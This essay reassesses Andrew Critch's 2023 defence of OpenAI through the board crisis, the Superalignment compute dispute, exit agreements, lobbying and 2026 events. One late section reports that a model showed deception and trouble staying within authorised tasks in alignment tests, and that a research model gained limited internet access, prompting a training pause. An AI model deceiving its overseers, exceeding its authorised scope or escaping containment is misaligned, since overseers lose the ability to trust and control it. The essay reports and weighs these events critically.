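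Suppose a company gains 1 from a safety agreement if its rival keeps it and loses 3 if the rival cheats. The company should sign only if it thinks the rival is more than 75% likely to keep the agreement. If a widely read post lowers its estimate from 80% to 70%, it won't sign. If 80% was accurate, the company misses an agreement worth making, and the post may also make the rival less inclined to keep one. But if the true chance was only 50%, the post helps the company avoid a bad deal.

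Critch's public example was a tweet in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would throw Hegseth away "like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch didn't believe they would, but he was more struck that none of the top-ranked replies questioned whether it was helpful to set military leaders and AI developers against each other.

The best objection came from a commenter who pointed out that enmity can be one-sided. If one group already treats another as an enemy, the second may be worse off if it doesn't do the same, and people who promote enmity usually believe they are speaking to that second group. Critch agreed that warning people about real enemies can help them, but said Yudkowsky had been attacking both Hegseth and Amodei in a series of posts, which was closer to stirring up both camps. Someone replying to Critch instead interpreted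 the tweet as a warning to political leaders in general that they had an enemy they hadn't noticed. Critch's chain hardly applies to people who give such warnings unless they are wrong about the facts.

Another commenter argued that anyone who had followed the relationship between Altman and Amodei could see that it went well beyond ordinary competition. Diplomats and policy researchers were making plans that assumed the two could work together, and the commenter thought they needed to know if that was false. Keeping quiet to avoid promoting enmity would leave them with bad plans.

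The angriest argument was about whether people who build superintelligence are actually enemies. One reader rejected "peaceful coexistence" with anyone who insists on building something that will probably destroy the human race, and said that if such people won't stop voluntarily, "they absolutely are enemies". Others replied that an AI researcher who is mistaken about the risk differs from someone who wants people dead, and that calling researchers murderers would make them harder to persuade. The first reader did not expect persuasion to work anyway, since someone else would always take the job for enough money, but accepted that "murder" was the wrong comparison and edited it out.

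### Treating OpenAI as an enemy

Critch's enmity post had 35 points by June 2026, against 268 for his 2023 post. The scores alone don't establish that LessWrong had turned against him. Votes against a post cancel votes for it, so a score of 35 can include many of both, and one reader asked why the post was "so downvoted (in addition to upvoted)". The 2023 post had also had three years to collect votes instead of three months. It covered a dozen topics and criticised nobody on the forum by name, while the newer post criticised Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong.

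People on LessWrong argued both sides. One writer said that LessWrong members should have been much more hostile to OpenAI from the start. Members had recommended jobs there, and Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, had developed training from human feedback at the company, a technique that later helped make ChatGPT possible. The writer argued that clear hostility would have prevented such mistakes, because people would have expected a company racing towards AGI to use all its research for that purpose, including what it called safety research. A critic replied that the community's attitude to OpenAI had been mixed to negative, and that attacks work better when the evidence for them is solid.

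This writer also wanted people to stay "cordial, polite and professional" with their enemies, which is compatible with Critch's plea to be nice. The dispute went beyond politeness. Critch wanted safety advocates to keep treating AI companies as possible partners, and the writer thought they had done so for too long.

Other hostile proposals were unpopular. *OpenAI employees* (2026), written after OpenAI agreed to military work on terms that Anthropic had refused, urged the company's staff to stay in their jobs and stop doing good work, for example by ignoring bugs. Commenters who thought OpenAI was endangering humanity objected that this was dishonest. One, who had protested outside its offices, said that an employee who loses faith in the company can simply quit. Another disliked Altman but expected the post to convince almost nobody at OpenAI because it was so obviously uncharitable to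 him. Some defended a milder version, in which employees do only what their contracts require.

The companies were also attacking each other. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's message relied on fear, restrictions and the belief that a small elite should control AI, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, responded that such caricatures encourage tribalism when companies urgently need to cooperate on safety. If talking about danger now hurts a company's business, rivals may do more than activists to discourage companies from talking about it.

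### The attack on Altman's home

According to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, setting an outside gate on fire. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. He was allegedly carrying a document that described a plan to kill Altman and referred to humanity's "impending extinction".

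Within days, people began to argue about who was to blame. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney criticised incendiary rhetoric about AI. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the safety community. But Covarrubias also said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be a constant effort.

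Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He had described a recent *New Yorker* investigation of him as "incendiary", which NonZero Newsletter interpreted as suggesting a link between the article and the attack. In Platformer, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that AI executives had themselves made the debate more heated. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Newton thought it strange to expect people who believed him to stay calm.

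Critch's idea of promoting enmity separates two kinds of statement that Krishnan and Newton treated as one. Critch has said for years that AI may kill everyone, which is frightening but identifies no villain, whereas calling the people building AI murderers casts them as enemies. It isn't clear which kind, if either, influenced the suspect. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that he had pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. One case can't establish that harsh criticism of OpenAI leads to violence.

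The attack did not silence Altman either. Later the same day he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that democracy must remain more powerful than companies. Newton agreed, but pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill on AI safety standards and for a weaker AI Act in Europe, and had backed an Illinois bill limiting its liability for serious harm. Critch had worried that criticism would make companies less candid about the danger, but a company can be candid about the danger and still resist laws meant to reduce it.

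## How does the defence of OpenAI read after the board crisis and the departures?

We can't know what would have happened if ChatGPT hadn't been released in 2022, but later events bear on other things Critch wrote about OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*. He thought the company did what it said it would do, and that its charter brought it "tremendous pressure" from staff and the public. He expected OpenAI to be open enough that he would know within a year or two whether he agreed with its approach to superintelligence. He also wanted more responsible investors to replace Microsoft.

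OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company's primary duty is to humanity. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A nonprofit board controlled the business and had no duty to make money for investors. Six months after Critch's post, the board used that control to fire Sam Altman as CEO.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

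On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it, as Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity. Microsoft offered the two men a new research division, with jobs for any colleagues who followed. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless both men returned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal, apologised for it. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

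The board gave no examples of what Altman had concealed. The chief operating officer told staff that the firing had nothing to do with safety practices, and the interim chief executive denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement on safety. Toner gave her account six months later. In an interview covered by Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she said the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She also said that all four directors who fired Altman had stopped believing what he told them. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because people inside OpenAI thought of the launch as a low-key research preview and few expected much to come of it.

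A more serious episode began in October 2023, when Toner co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot. According to the *New Yorker*, Altman then approached other directors one by one about replacing her, and some of them concluded, after comparing notes, that he had misrepresented their views to each other. A person familiar with Altman's side said he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone.

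OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not release the full report, and the review covered only the events around the dismissal, so it left open whether Altman had been candid on other matters.

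Critch was right that OpenAI's staff could put tremendous pressure on the company, but in November 2023 they put it on the directors whose job was to uphold the charter. They did this because many of them admired Altman, the board wouldn't explain itself, and a pending share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion would have made a lot of them rich. They also didn't think they were betraying the mission. In their letter, they complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Employees can appeal to a charter and still disagree about what it requires, and in this case almost all of them sided with the person the board was trying to restrain.

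Critch could perhaps have foreseen some of this. He knew that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money, and anyone could have guessed that employees with valuable shares would dislike a board that put those shares at risk. But the directors' distrust of Altman was private. One LessWrong commenter who followed the affair closely thought even the board had good reason to trust Altman for years, since he had helped to build the structure that allowed it to fire him. On this view, Altman was sincere at first and changed his mind once the company became a huge success.

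In December 2023 Wei Dai drew a different lesson on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, had backed Altman with funding and credibility in return for a board seat. Dai thought they had no good reason to trust him. They had then generally avoided criticising Altman or OpenAI in public and, as far as Dai could tell, in private. Toner had apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper, and then the board fired Altman without warning. Dai wasn't sure whether effective altruists should get better at politics or do less of it.

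This is awkward for Critch, who had complained of too much criticism. Both complaints could be true, since he was writing about the world at large and Dai about a small group with unusual access. The public could easily attack a chatbot's mistakes, but the people who knew how OpenAI made decisions mostly kept quiet, and it turned out that some had signed agreements requiring them to.

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

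In July 2023, six weeks after Critch's post, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Because this safety promise included a number, it was the clearest test of whether OpenAI would do what it said.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Sutskever was polite and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and had never given it a budget close to 20%. OpenAI did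 not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would equal 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. OpenAI shut down the team less than a year into the four years it had to deliver, which weakens the defence that it still had time. Fortune's sources also said the shortage was long-standing.

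Critch can't be faulted for not foreseeing that OpenAI would break a promise it had not yet made. In May 2023 he was judging a record that consisted mostly of product releases, access policies and public statements, and he said that OpenAI had done roughly what he expected from its announcements. Giving up scarce chips is a much greater sacrifice for a company than releasing a model gradually, so that record was a poor guide to whether OpenAI would keep the later promise.

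### The exit agreements

Days after Leike left, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, had refused and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

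Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back former employees' shares. Those powers were therefore in place a month before Critch praised the company's openness. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he was lying.

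Within a week OpenAI had dropped the clauses from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from them. Critch's idea of accountability worked quickly here because current staff were angry and the public could read the documents, but it worked only after somebody leaked them. Before the leak, outsiders who heard no complaints from former employees could not tell whether they were satisfied or protecting their savings.

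The agreements also affect Critch's expectation that he would be able to judge OpenAI's approach to superintelligence by May 2025. By then he had plenty of published material to judge from, including OpenAI's framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities, its reports on the risks of individual models and its long specification of how its models should behave. But OpenAI disclosed much less about how it was run than about its models and the risks it feared. People had to learn from resignations and reporters whether it gave its safety researchers enough chips and what its directors thought of its chief executive.

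### Calling for regulation and opposing it

Critch had especially liked OpenAI's testimony to Congress, in which Altman proposed that the government license powerful models. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of the most expensive models test for catastrophic risks and write down how they would manage them. It would also have let the state sue these developers, but it did not require licenses.

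OpenAI opposed the bill. According to Fortune (2024), it suggested that companies would leave California and said that Congress should make the rules. Wiener called the claim about companies leaving a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. He also pointed out, according to The Decoder, that the bill would have large laboratories do the safety testing they had already promised to do.

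In an open letter, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, criticised the company for opposing an AI safety bill. "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it," they wrote of Altman, as quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*. Digital Trends reported that they thought OpenAI's appeal to Congress was insincere, since Congress had made clear that it would not pass meaningful rules. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position. It had endorsed several bills in Congress and argued that rules for the most advanced AI belong at the federal level because they affect national security.

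The federal argument is respectable, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had said it would accept the same bill from Congress. One of its critics asked at the time whether it would. OpenAI also backed a California bill on labelling AI-generated content that month, so it did not object to state laws on principle, though labelling has less to do with national security. Anthropic had also objected to SB 1047, but it proposed specific changes. After legislators adopted some of them, it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

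While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Critch published a short post about hypocrisy. People often call AI companies hypocrites for building something they describe as an extinction threat, and he thought the accusation lumped together very different kinds of conduct. A company that says nobody should build AGI without regulation, and therefore doesn't build it, is not a hypocrite at all. The others fall into three groups:

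- *Reformative hypocrisy*: the company openly builds AGI, says the law should not allow this, and works to get it regulated.
- *Erosive hypocrisy*: the company says much the same but calls regulation hopeless and does nothing to bring it about.
- *Dishonest hypocrisy*: the company either builds AGI in secret while condemning it, or builds it openly and calls for regulation while covertly undermining it. Critch called the second version "feigning opposition". (It is 3b in his list, though he once refers to it as 3a.)

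Critch thought reformative hypocrisy could be better for the world than abstaining from a dangerous business, because the company can spend the profits on getting that business regulated. He wanted people to reward it, but warned that feigned opposition to the business can pass for it for a long time. Some readers disliked the label. One compared such a company to a person who campaigns for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, whom nobody would call a hypocrite. Another asked what regulation a company could sensibly call for if nobody yet knew how to make AGI safe.

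Critch's post did not name any company. In May 2023 OpenAI looked like a good example of the reformative kind. A month later *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken the draft AI Act, partly so that its general-purpose models would not automatically count as high-risk. The lobbying was closer to feigned opposition, because Altman was touring the world calling for regulation when the documents came out. Critch could not have known about the documents when he wrote his defence.

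OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to classify. The company opposed the bill in a public letter while still saying it wanted federal rules. Critch's categories have no obvious place for a company that sincerely favours regulation in general and openly fights a particular bill. Such a company might have good objections to each bill and still, over ten years, help to ensure that no binding law passes. Whether it supports laws that would burden it is a better test than whether it is honest. The federal bills that OpenAI cited in 2024 mostly concerned research, education and voluntary testing. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, but Altman had proposed licensing, which is a form of prior approval, two years earlier.

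One reader thought Elon Musk fit the description of a reformative hypocrite better than anyone else building AGI. Musk had asked politicians for regulation for years, founded an AI company after failing to get it, and supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to that company. But the reader also thought Musk was doing vast harm. Calling a company a reformative hypocrite is a judgement about its honesty and political efforts, and such a company can still make the race worse.

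### Who owns OpenAI?

Critch wanted the world to buy OpenAI back from Microsoft and to bar Microsoft from developing AGI. He said he had no reason to think the purchase would happen, but he had some hope that both ideas might appeal to people with concerns other than extinction. The board crisis strengthened the case he had made in May, because Microsoft's job offer allowed OpenAI's staff to threaten a mass resignation at little risk. But Microsoft used its influence to support the chief executive of the company Critch was defending, which is a problem for his wider view.

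In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees, charities and academics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block it. In May 2025 the company backed down and said the nonprofit would keep control. This is the best evidence for Critch's belief that outsiders could hold OpenAI to its founding promises, although the objectors relied on charity law and the two attorneys general as well as on the charter.

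The company completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new for-profit corporation and kept the right to appoint its directors. Critch had wanted Microsoft out of both OpenAI and the AGI race. Instead, Microsoft received about 27% of the corporation, worth some $135 billion, and became its largest single shareholder. The new contract also explicitly allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, which its previous agreement had restricted.

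Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their commercial ties. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI, a story helsinkiandrew (2026) posted for discussion as *Microsoft and OpenAI end their exclusive and revenue-sharing deal*. The change gives Microsoft less influence over OpenAI, but it does not bring in the more responsible owners Critch had in mind.

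### Pauses and dismissals in 2026

The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from 2026. That September, it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Cancelling a flagship product weeks before its launch is expensive, and OpenAI did so while its rivals were making progress. The decision also fits OpenAI's statement in February 2023, before Critch's post, that if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, "we would significantly change our plans" for releasing models.

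OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also paused some training for two weeks in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It also introduced safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its next use. The September pause is not evidence of foresight, because it followed a containment failure. But OpenAI disclosed that failure, and Critch had feared that criticism would teach AI companies to hide such things.

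On OpenAI's alignment blog, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He accepted that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI, but wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Willison 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees of OpenAI and other leading laboratories had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Critch had hoped for this kind of pressure from staff, though they directed it at the government rather than at their employers.

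Then, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the Associated Press, the researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

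Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules covered it. A company may have good reasons to protect its secrets even from evaluators it works with. But METR can only check OpenAI's claims if employees feel able to talk to it frankly, and three dismissals may make them more cautious even if the company was right.

### What Critch has said since

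Critch's LessWrong profile lists no post about the board crisis or the departures, and nothing at all between 9 October 2023 and 14 June 2024, when both happened. He may have had many reasons for not posting, so the gap does not show that he changed his mind.

Critch did repeat part of his defence in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, from October 2024. He wrote that the release of what he called "ChatGPT-4" had done far more to make policymakers aware of AGI than everyone who wrote arguments and reports about it. He argued that people believe what they have tried for themselves, and that when everyone uses a product, they also know that others have seen the same thing, which helps them coordinate. OpenAI's later conduct does not refute this, because a company can break its promises and still have released a product that made people aware of AGI.

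In the same essay he was less trusting of the people who build AI. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thought more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, were content to see AI replace humanity. He didn't say how many of them worked at OpenAI.
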